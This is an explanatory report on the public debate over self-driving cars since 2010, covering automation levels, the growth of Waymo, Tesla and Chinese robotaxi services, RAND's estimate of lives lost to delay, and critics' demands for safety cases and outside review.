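# The public debate over self-driving cars since 2010

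## How self-driving cars came onto public roads

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to steer, brake, accelerate and watch the road in place of a human driver. Engineers had been building experimental ones for decades when Google disclosed in October 2010 that its cars had driven 140,000 miles, mostly on public roads in California. Since then companies, governments, unions, safety researchers and city residents have argued over whether such cars should be on the road in large numbers, what proof of safety their makers should provide, and who has the right to decide. As of late 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, gives more than half a million paid rides a week in American cities with nobody at the wheel, and Chinese companies run large fleets of their own.

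### The levels of automation

The term "self-driving" covers very different vehicles. Most engineers and regulators classify them on a six-level scale based on how the car and the human divide the driving. SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, published the scale in 2014 and last revised it in 2021. The US Department of Transportation and the United Nations have both adopted it, according to *Levels of Automation*, a carmakers' guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation.

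| Level | What the car does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns, or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both together | Drives, with some help |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road at all times, ready to take over |
| 3 | Does all the driving in limited conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set areas and conditions, and brings itself to a safe stop if it cannot go on | Nothing; the car may be empty |
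| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. According to ANSI (the American National Standards Institute), the driver does some or all of the driving up to Level 2, while from Level 3 the system does all of it when switched on. SAE International's early summary of the scale, *Automated Driving*, drew the line in the same place, based on who monitors the surroundings. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, gives a rule that is easier to remember: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

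In this report, driver assistance means Level 2. The best-known example is Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is also Level 2, despite its name. A driverless car is a Level 4 car, which does all the driving with nobody at the wheel, within set areas and conditions. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. No Level 5 car is in service.

People often use evidence about driver assistance to argue about driverless cars, and vice versa. When a Tesla on Autopilot hits a parked fire engine, both the software and the human who was supposed to watch it have failed. The crash is good evidence about how well people supervise a machine that mostly works, but much weaker evidence about a Waymo, which has different sensors and software and no supervisor in the car. Waymo's crash record comes from particular cities that the company chose and prepared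 for, so it has little bearing on a private owner's Tesla on a country road.

A Level 4 prototype usually carries a safety driver, who takes over if the system makes a mistake. SAE still classes the car as Level 4 because its scale is based on what the designers intend the system to do. The car's performance in these tests depends on both the software and the safety driver, so Waymo bases its safety figures on rider-only miles, which its cars drive with no human driver inside. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, uses its Standing General Order of 2021 to require companies to report crashes involving either driver assistance or automated driving, and it publishes the two sets of reports separately.

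### Tests and first state laws, 2010 to 2013

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford computer scientist whose team had won a 2005 desert race for robot cars sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Several of Google's first engineers came from teams that had competed in DARPA's contests. When Google announced the project in 2010, it had seven cars, most of them Toyota Priuses with a spinning laser sensor on the roof. Each carried a safety driver and a technician. Google held that driving the cars on public roads was legal in California because a person at the wheel could take control at any moment.

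Nevada passed the first state law on autonomous vehicles in June 2011, after lobbying by Google. The law required the state's motor vehicle department to write rules, and in May 2012 the department issued its first test licence, for a Google Prius. Florida passed its own law that spring. In September 2012 Governor Jerry Brown signed California's law at Google's headquarters. It put the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in charge of regulating the cars, and from September 2014 companies needed a DMV permit to test them. The states' early lead reflected a long-standing division of responsibility. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* describes how the federal government has traditionally overseen vehicle safety, while states have licensed drivers and local governments have regulated the use of roads. Self-driving cars fall under all three because the car is also the driver.

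### Promises and investment, 2014 to 2018

In May 2014 Google showed a small two-seat prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. Over the next four years most large carmakers and several technology companies bought or built a self-driving division. Uber opened a laboratory in Pittsburgh in 2015, staffed largely from Carnegie Mellon University, and in September 2016 it started carrying passengers there in self-driving cars with safety drivers. General Motors bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016. In December of that year Google's project became Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. Ford pledged $1 billion to a start-up called Argo AI in 2017. It also promised a ride-hailing car without a steering wheel by 2021 but, like most of its rivals, missed its deadline. In 2018 Cruise secured commitments of $2.25 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank and $2.75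 billion from Honda.

In October 2015 Tesla switched on Autopilot in cars that its customers already owned. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, presented driver assistance as a stage on the way to full autonomy. Because customers did the driving and supervising, Tesla's software was used on far more roads than any test fleet could cover.

China's main self-driving programmes began in the same years. The search company Baidu launched its Apollo programme in 2017. Pony.ai, founded in 2016, worked on Level 4 from the start and opened a pilot service in Guangzhou in 2018, according to *小马智行* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

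In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. That December, Waymo began charging for rides in the Phoenix suburbs, still mostly with a safety driver in the front seat. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on public roads and about one year to drive the next 10 million, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

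### First driverless services and retreat, 2020 to 2024

In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area, where anyone with the app could hail a car with no one in it. Elsewhere the industry was shrinking. Uber handed its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, at the end of 2020, Lyft sold its own to Toyota in 2021, and Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in 2022.

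The next city was San Francisco, where driving was harder. In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger transport in the state, allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in up to 30 cars, at night and in part of the city. On August 10, 2023, over the objections of city officials, the commissioners voted three to one to let both Cruise and Waymo charge fares throughout San Francisco at any hour.

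Cruise operated under that permission for about ten weeks. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise, which then had about 950 cars, stopped operating nationwide. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending about $10 billion, though it is now rebuilding a self-driving programme, according to The Next Web's *New York City has defeated Waymo*.

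### Paid service at scale, 2024 to 2026

Waymo remained the only large robotaxi operator in the United States. It dropped its waiting lists in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November, then entered Austin and Atlanta through Uber's app in 2025. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 100,000 that August and 250,000 in April 2025. The Next Web reported that by June 2026 the company was giving more than 500,000 a week in ten cities and aiming for a million by the end of the year. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) still gave the figure as "more than half a million" in mid-November, so the target looks distant.

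Waymo reported those national totals itself. California's figures are more reliable because operators must file trip data with the California Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week. That was a record, and 50% above September 2025. Total rides for the quarter were 3% below the previous quarter, after a weak July and August. Compared with the national figure, the September number suggests that California still supplies about two-thirds of Waymo's rides.

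Waymo's service area has grown faster than its number of rides. The company opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, bringing its total to 14 cities according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), though others count 13 metropolitan areas. It admitted riders in the three new cities gradually at first, but since October anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio can hail a car, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Later that month, Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles to its territory in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). But in November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after incidents in construction zones, and the company suspended freeway rides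 nationwide while continuing service on city streets, according to *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* (Dnistran).

Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city. Bloomberg's estimates, reproduced in September in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), total at least 3,600 cars: more than 1,200 around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix, 300 in Austin, 200 each in Atlanta and Miami, and 100 or fewer in most of the newer markets. Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026. Phoenix accounts for 92.1 million of them, the Bay Area for 82.4 million, Los Angeles for 67.1 million, and Austin and Atlanta for the rest, so the total seems to leave out the newer cities.

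Tesla started its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with ten or twelve Model Y cars and an employee in each to supervise. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet did not appear to be running without these employees until August 2026. James (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that Tesla's unsupervised distance rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by September 3. On December 2 the company announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari noted that it had not made clear whether the total included supervised driving, so it can't be reliably compared with Waymo's rider-only total. According to a tracker based on crowd-sourced and public data, the fleet has more than 1,300 vehicles, most of them in Texas and Florida. Some are Cybercabs, two-door cars with no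 steering wheel or pedals, which run in Austin and Dallas and are due in Miami on December 10.

Zoox, a smaller company that Amazon bought in 2020, builds a boxy vehicle with seats that face each other and no driver's controls. It opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 with free rides, and also operates in San Francisco.

The Chinese operators are closer to Waymo in size. Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October 2026, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on Baidu's quarterly results. Its cars had covered more than 390 million kilometres (about 240 million miles) in autonomous mode, a looser measure than rider-only miles. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on September 30 and aims to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Pony AI, 2026). In Guangzhou it serves a connected area of more than 1,000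 square kilometres. It still loses money, with an operating loss of $68.7 million in the third quarter on revenue of $44.6 million. WeRide, the third large Chinese company, had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July and a presence in over 60 cities in 13 countries, according to 虎嗅网.

Growth in China has also had setbacks. The authorities stopped granting robotaxi permits for several months in 2026 after a mass breakdown in Wuhan, and resumed in July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026). That month Apollo Go began road tests in London with Uber and Lyft (TechNode, *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time*, 2026). In September Pony.ai began carrying invited passengers in Zagreb with no one at the wheel, which it describes as a European first. Waymo is also preparing to enter London and Tokyo.

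### The parties to the debate

Waymo has driven the most driverless miles and publishes its own safety research. Tesla relies on cameras, while most rivals also use laser or radar sensors, and it hopes to turn a mass-market car into a robotaxi. Uber no longer develops self-driving technology but offers other companies' robotaxis on its app. It lobbies for laws that would require ride-hailing networks to use both robotaxis and human drivers.

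The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls. It is part of the Department of Transportation, which sets each administration's policy on automated driving. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigates selected crashes and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them. Congress has not yet passed a national law on driverless cars. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether self-driving cars may operate on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers.

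The Teamsters, a union many of whose members drive for a living, oppose driverless vehicles in state legislatures across the country. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which has roughly 28,000 drivers, has also opposed them in the largest American taxi market. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of consumer groups and insurers, presses for binding federal standards before the cars are widely deployed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, studies crash data from both human and automated driving. Some doctors call the cars a public health measure, and the National Federation of the Blind wants them for people who cannot drive. City transport officials often have little legal power over the driverless cars on their streets. Advocates of public transport, walking and cycling ask whether cities should make room for more cars of any kind.

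## The case for deploying them quickly

Supporters of rapid deployment argue that ordinary driving kills so many people that delaying self-driving cars causes deaths. Waymo and other companies make this argument, as do Mothers Against Drunk Driving, some doctors, and economists such as Alex Tabarrok and Veronique de Rugy, both of George Mason University. Disability organisations add that the cars would allow people who cannot drive to travel alone.

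### The cost of delay

An estimated 36,640 people died in American road crashes in 2025, about 100 a day, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). That was 6.7% fewer than in 2024. The argument from these deaths has five steps:

1. Human drivers will go on killing people at roughly this rate unless something replaces them or makes them safer.
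2. Some driverless cars already crash less often than human drivers on the same roads.
3. Each mile that moves from a human driver to one of these cars therefore lowers the expected number of deaths.
4. A rule that keeps the cars off the road until they are nearly perfect gives up those savings for as long as it lasts.
5. Regulators should therefore compare a driverless car with the human driver it would replace, and not with a perfect driver.

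The evidence for the second step comes mostly from Waymo, which claimed in September that its cars had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The third step holds only if the passenger would otherwise have gone by car. Someone who takes a robotaxi instead of a train is probably worse off, as The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* concedes in a footnote.

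Supporters think governments neglect the deaths self-driving cars could prevent because nobody can name the victims. De Rugy (2026), in *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?*, imagines a woman in Los Angeles who gets home because the car that would have hit her had no human driver. She never finds out, and no newspaper reports it. Reason's *Driverless Cars* compares the problem to drug approval. An official who approves a dangerous drug faces press coverage and hearings, while patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know what they missed. Tabarrok calls the result an "invisible graveyard" in *Trial Lawyers Lobby Against Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), on the blog Marginal Revolution.

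Jonathan Slotkin, a doctor at a trauma centre, made the medical case for quick deployment in a New York Times article and then in a radio interview, NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025). He said that people accept reckless human drivers as a necessary risk of getting around but want robots to be perfect, and that the right standard lies somewhere in between. Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, agrees that the cars could save lives but wants a stricter standard. He argues that commercial aviation has almost no passenger deaths because political leaders decided that nothing worse was safe enough.

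Some supporters exaggerate the immediate harm of waiting. Caleb Watney, then a policy analyst at a free-market think tank, said that each day without driverless cars meant another 90 to 100 potential deaths, according to R Street Institute's *Regulators are eager for driverless cars—and I might lose a bet*. But no government could replace every car in a day. Waymo was driving about 4 million miles a week in spring 2026, or roughly 210 million a year, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, reported in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, human drivers covering that distance would be in crashes that kill two or three people a year, so even a flawless Waymo fleet of that size would save only that many. Larger estimates of the lives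 lost to delay depend on how much sooner driverless cars could take over a large share of traffic.

### RAND's estimate

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a non-profit research organisation, tried to estimate those larger numbers in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a policy of letting people buy driverless cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

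Their model takes its assumptions from the user. These include how much people will drive, how fast ordinary cars will become safer, how quickly driverless cars will spread and improve, and whether cars already sold can receive the improvements. The model then calculates deaths each year with and without driverless cars. It does not predict which assumptions will prove right, as Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. They ran it for 500 possible futures, two of which appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017):

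| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% safer) by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Driverless cars cover 80% of miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths. It did not save more lives over the long term in any of the futures that Kalra and Groves tested. In the short term, deploying early saved more lives in nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017). The two policies saved about the same number of lives only when the cars improved rapidly without wide use. Kalra and Groves thought this implausible because the software improves with driving experience, and small test fleets do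 not drive much.

Events since then have cast doubt on that judgement. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, yet Waymo's cars improved a great deal while the fleet was still small. In December 2024, a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers, according to Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This*. The study covered only 25 million miles, whereas Americans drive more than 3 trillion a year. Injury claims are also a different measure from the deaths in RAND's model, but the result suggests that a company can get close to RAND's stricter standards before its cars are common. This weakens the argument for releasing mediocre cars so that they can learn, but strengthens the argument for expanding a service that is already good, because further waiting would bring less improvement.

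### A worked example

A simpler calculation shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose that 36,640 people would die every year without driverless cars, and that these cars gain two percentage points of all traffic each year after launch, the average pace in RAND's early scenario. The lives saved in a year are then:

36,640 × the driverless share of traffic × the safety gain

Cars that are 10% safer arrive now under the early policy, while cars that are 90% safer arrive in 15 years under the late policy. The table shows the lives saved over 30 years.

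| Assumption about the early cars | Early policy | Late policy |
|---|---|---|
| They never improve | 33,000 | 74,000 |
| They improve steadily and are 90% safer by year 15 | 275,000 | 74,000 |
| They improve at that pace, but a backlash in year 3 bans them for 20 years | 17,000 | 74,000 |

In the top row, the early cars' share of traffic rises from zero to 60% and averages 30% over 30 years, so they save about 33,000 lives (36,640 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 30). The late cars average 15% of traffic over their 15 years and save about 74,000 (36,640 × 0.15 × 0.90 × 15), so waiting is the right policy if the early cars never get better.

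The early policy saves more lives in the middle row even though both policies produce a 90% safer car in the same year. By then the early cars already make up 30% of traffic and have all received the improvements, while the late policy has no cars on the road. To reach the early cars' 60% share by year 30, the late cars would have to gain four percentage points of traffic a year, twice the assumed pace. Even then they would have saved only about 148,000 lives.

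In the bottom row's scenario, the cars return in year 23, 90% safer but with no share of traffic. On these numbers, even if a late launch carried no risk of a backlash, waiting would save more lives on average only if an early launch had more than about a 78% chance of causing one.

### Whether early failures could set the technology back

Opponents of an early launch can point out that its benefits would be hard to see, while the public would hear about the deaths. In the example, once cars that are 10% safer make up 2% of traffic, they save about 73 lives a year, but around 660 people still die in crashes involving them.

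Kalra and Groves took this risk seriously. Groves warned that if the public was not ready for deaths, the technology might go "on ice for 20 years", according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*. People who cite their report in favour of the lowest possible bar leave out its conclusion that a standard of just better than average might be too permissive, given what people expect of machines, and that a middle ground might save the most lives.

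So far, failures have hurt particular companies more than the technology. Cruise never recovered from its 2023 crash, but Waymo kept expanding. China stopped issuing robotaxi permits after the Wuhan breakdown and resumed within months. Both setbacks were far smaller for the industry than the one Groves feared. But neither involved deaths caused by a fault shared by a whole fleet, so they are weak evidence of how the public would react to such deaths.

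Many supporters would reduce the risk by being selective about companies. Second Thoughts would limit rapid expansion to those with a record like Waymo's, then speed up permits for their depots and charging connections. The Argument says a city deciding whether to admit Waymo should look at Waymo's record, not the average of every company that has built a robotaxi. This approach is much narrower than opening the roads to any car its maker calls self-driving, and newcomers would still have the problem of building up a record.

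Slotkin argues that the cars' mistakes are easier to fix than people's. When Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, the company issued a recall to update the software. Human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses hundreds of thousands of times a year, he says, because they are impatient.

Tabarrok would rely on insurance. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act of 2018, one insurer covers the vehicle whether a person or the software is driving. The insurer pays the victim and then recovers the money from the manufacturer if the software was at fault. Victims do not have to prove a defect, and a company with dangerous cars should face higher premiums. Tabarrok thinks this would discourage crashes better than lawsuits do, and would let insurers decide what to charge Tesla. The approach should work well for a large fleet with a long record. For a new company, insurers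 would have few past claims to go on, and much of their data would come from its first crashes that hurt people.

Zipper argued in Bloomberg in January 2026 that other road safety measures might save lives for less money than self-driving cars, even if the cars are safer. The Argument replied that taxpayers pay nothing for Waymo, and that a city can both build protected bike lanes and allow robotaxis.

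### The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes

Before driverless cars had much of a safety record, their supporters often argued that human error caused 94% of crashes, so removing the human driver could prevent nearly all of them.

The 94% figure comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015). Between 2005 and 2007, the agency's researchers investigated 5,470 crashes at the scene and normally gave each one a single "critical reason", often the last failure before the crash. They assigned 94% of these reasons to drivers, 2% to vehicles and 2% to the environment, and could not identify the rest. Of the drivers' errors, 41% were failures to notice something, such as inattention, and 33% were bad decisions, such as driving too fast.

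The same document warns that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". If a speeding driver on a wide, badly lit road looks at a phone and hits a pedestrian, the survey might record only the inattention. A lower speed limit or better lighting might also have prevented the crash.

NHTSA then ignored its own warning and stated on its website that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error," calling this the root of automated vehicles' potential to save lives, according to Vice. Jack Danielson, a senior NHTSA official, told Congress much the same in 2017, according to Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020). Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, called the agency's use of the figure "dangerous" in an Associated Press story that Sentinel Colorado carried in January 2022. She objected that citing the number excused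 road designers and regulators, and that companies were using it to suggest their cars would fix everything. NHTSA removed the figure days after the story, according to Streetsblog USA's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022).

Human error also includes mistakes that software could repeat. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) estimated that replacing every car with a self-driving one might prevent only about a third of crashes if the new cars drove too much like people. That estimate counted as preventable only the crashes caused purely by failures of perception (24%) or by an incapacitated driver (10%), according to AASHTO Journal's *Study: Autonomous Programming Key to Crash Reduction*. An industry consortium replied that the share rose to 72% if the cars also avoided speeding and obeyed traffic laws, Fudzilla reported.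 The difference depends largely on whether companies program their cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

Supporters can now compare crash rates directly, so they no longer need the 94% figure. An independent study found Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). RAND's calculation did not depend on the figure either, because its model uses an assumed crash rate for driverless cars and does not include the causes of human crashes.

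### Access and personal safety

For people who cannot drive, the main attraction is being able to travel without asking anyone for help. Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype in 2015. Blind passengers with guide dogs have complained for years that ride-hailing drivers refuse to take them, and the US Justice Department sued Uber over such refusals in 2025. A robotaxi has no driver to refuse a service animal, a benefit that Waymo promotes with the American Council of the Blind, according to Route Fifty's *Across New York, debate about the inevitability of driverless cars begins*.

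Wheelchair users have gained less. Waymo's Jaguars have no ramp, so passengers who cannot leave their wheelchairs have had to book a van with a human driver. Older people often need transport for years after they stop driving, on average about seven years for men and ten for women, according to a 2002 study in the American Journal of Public Health. Robotaxis could help many of them, but some also need help walking or carrying bags to the door, which a car with no driver cannot provide.

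*Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), an article in the Southern California Law Review, suggests that robotaxis could compete with suburban and rural public transport where buses are infrequent and carry few people. It describes the benefit to people who cannot afford to drive as less certain, since an old used car may cost less than the same travel by robotaxi.

Some passengers, many of them women, say they feel safer without a stranger at the wheel. Uber's first American safety report, published in 2019, counted 5,981 reports of sexual assault over two years and 2.3 billion trips. A robotaxi removes the risk of assault by a driver, and because riders made up almost half of those accused, it also removes a risk to drivers. But it can create other problems. In San Francisco in 2024, men stood in front of a Waymo and harassed the woman inside while the car stayed where it was. Uber's figures help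 explain why riders might prefer a car without a driver, but they don't measure how much safer a robotaxi is overall.

### Who funds the supporters

Paige Carbone, a regional director of Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), told Route Fifty that Waymo had given the charity financial support as part of their partnership. MADD has an obvious reason of its own to favor cars that don't depend on a sober driver, but its endorsement is not independent evidence that Waymo's cars are safe. Route Fifty also describes a partnership between Waymo and the American Council of the Blind but does not report any payment.

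Waymo has spent at least $2.5 million since 2019 lobbying officials in New York City and New York State, and has invited at least 12 state lawmakers to try its cars in other cities. Google belongs to the Partnership for New York City, a business group whose president calls driverless cars inevitable.

Some of the writers and researchers have family ties to the industry. The Argument's article disclosed that its author's wife works at Google. When RAND published its study, Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving company he had co-founded, and he had earlier worked on Google's project. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report, which it funded with donations and its own income.

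Supporters say their opponents have money at stake as well. Tabarrok accuses trial lawyers of protecting their income from car crashes, noting that American motor insurers pay out $180 billion to $220 billion a year. De Rugy thinks unions matter more. She cites a count by Brian Chau, who runs a technology policy group, in which unions accounted for 78% of the organisations opposing the cars and nearly 70% of the spending. Chau concedes that his measures are imperfect.

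## The case for proving safety first

Many critics of rapid expansion agree that driverless cars could save lives, and some accept that Waymo's cars already crash less often than human drivers do. They object that each company decides for itself when its cars are ready, and they want outsiders to check the evidence before the fleets grow.

Philip Koopman, an engineer long based at Carnegie Mellon University, has made this case in the most detail. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University who once advised NHTSA on safety, said in July 2023 that Americans wanted "common sense regulations" for the cars rather than none, according to Streetsblog California (2023). Cathy Chase, the president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Streetsblog USA (2024) that the technology was "not ready for prime time". She has since called for minimum federal safety standards,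 AI Online reported.

### Consent

A robotaxi passenger accepts some risk in return for a ride, but a cyclist in the next lane is exposed to risk without choosing it or getting a ride. Michael Brooks (2026), who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told a House subcommittee in January that people could die in "an experiment for which they did not volunteer".

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) makes the complaint more exact with four questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson: whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, whether they have any control over it, whether they know how large it is, and whether the decision-maker profits from exposing them. For the cyclist, the answers to all four are unfavorable. On the third question, *Autonomous Vehicles Do We Really Know The Risks* (2022) argues that people can hardly consent to the cars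 without clear information about their safety, and praises California for publishing companies' incident reports.

Nobody consents to drunk or careless human drivers either. If a robotaxi replaces a more dangerous human driver, the cyclist is better off even if she never agreed to it. The consent argument is therefore strongest when a company has only a limited safety record, as Uber did in 2018 and Tesla did when it launched in Austin. Companies can't get the agreement of every person on the street, so in practice the argument becomes a demand that elected officials decide. In a December 2024 survey by Consumer Reports (2026), 52% of American adults wanted their local government to keep that power.

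### No federal driving test

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. No federal official approves a new model before it goes on sale, though NHTSA can test cars afterwards and order recalls. In the European Union, a national authority must approve an automated driving system before it can be sold.

American makers certify that a car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which consist mostly of tests for particular features such as brakes, lights and airbags. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) calls these standards necessary but insufficient, because they barely address how an automated car drives. State driving tests don't cover this either, because they test human drivers. A company can therefore meet every federal standard without showing that its software stops for a school bus.

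The existing standards are also written for cars with a steering wheel and pedals. A maker that leaves them out can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption, which Zoox received in the summer of 2026. Tesla did not seek one for its Cybercab, and the agency opened an investigation, according to Bode (2026) in the blog Techdirt. Because Tesla certifies its own cars, the argument over whether the Cybercab was legal began only after the car was on the road.

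NHTSA usually acts on bad driving only after a pattern of incidents, and Brooks calls its enforcement slow and often ineffective. In summer 2026, the agency announced policies to speed up deployment and prepare a national framework (Fischer 2026, *Green Lights and Red Flags*). But Axios reported that performance standards written for driverless cars remain a longer-term aim.

### What an average can hide

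Engineers use the term "positive risk balance" when driverless cars do less harm in total than the drivers they replace. Koopman and Widen think this isn't enough to show that a car is safe, partly because some people can face a higher risk even when total harm falls.

A fall in the overall injury rate can hide a rise in injuries to one group. Suppose that human drivers in one district injure 90 people in cars and 10 on foot each year, while driverless cars covering the same distance would injure 20 in cars and 20 on foot. Total injuries would fall by 60%, but pedestrian injuries would double. Waymo's published studies show fewer injuries to pedestrians as well, but another company's cars could have a different pattern.

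Koopman and Widen's real example is the Tenderloin, a small, poor district of San Francisco. The city's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis getting in its way, and 11 of them were in the Tenderloin. The district has an unusually high number of emergency calls, so the count does not show that the cars behaved worse there. But a car that blocks a fire engine is more dangerous in a place that needs fire engines more often. The department could not definitively link any of the incidents to an injury, and a crash rate would not count most of them.

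Koopman would judge individual incidents against a careful and competent driver, a phrase that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 also uses. After a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company said that an attentive human would have hit the child at a higher speed. Koopman objected in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's model of a good driver only measures how the driver reacts once a hazard appears, whereas a careful person would have slowed down earlier on seeing double-parked cars and children arriving for school. He had not seen the video and admitted he did not know whether the Waymo had slowed, so his criticism of the model is better supported than his criticism of the car.

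A reader asked Koopman whether rare failures would be worth accepting if the cars caused far fewer deaths overall. Koopman replied that society would judge robotaxis incident by incident, even if that was not the best policy on "a purely utilitarian basis". He was mostly predicting what the public would tolerate, which does not show that a city should reject cars that would save lives.

### New software and new cities

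A company can change overnight how its whole fleet drives, whereas a human driver's habits change slowly. Yoshida and Koopman argue in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* that major software changes tend to invalidate a fleet's past miles as evidence of its safety.

This matters most for deaths, which are rare. If a fleet drives some distance without a death, its true death rate is, with 95% confidence, below three deaths per that distance. To show that it beats the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death. Waymo was driving 4 million miles a week in spring 2026, and at that pace it would need about 16 months. If Waymo makes major changes to its software more often than that, no single version will drive far enough to pass this test.

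But miles driven on earlier software are still useful evidence, because new versions keep much of it. Injuries are also common enough to provide useful evidence much sooner than deaths do. Waymo's crash rate has stayed low through years of updates, which is a good reason to expect the next one to be safe, though it gives less assurance against a single mistake that reaches every car at once.

New cities raise a similar problem, because a safety record from one city may not hold in another. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) put Waymo's crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco. Neither figure is a good guide to how safely the cars would drive in a Denver winter.

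### What the critics ask for

Advocates of proving safety first mainly demand a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. A company might start with the claim that its car can carry passengers in Phoenix without a driver. It would then divide this into smaller claims, such as that the car detects pedestrians at night and that it stops safely if a sensor fails, and support each with test results. A reviewer can look for weak evidence and dangers the company missed.

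Koopman and Widen compare three industry standards that deal with different sources of danger:

| Standard | What it deals with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Parts or software that malfunction | A braking computer fails |
| ISO 21448 | A design that works as intended but can't handle a situation | A car tracks the front half of a long, jointed bus and hits the back half |
| UL 4600 | The remaining risk of the whole system, argued in a safety case | Many small risks, each acceptable alone, add up to too much |

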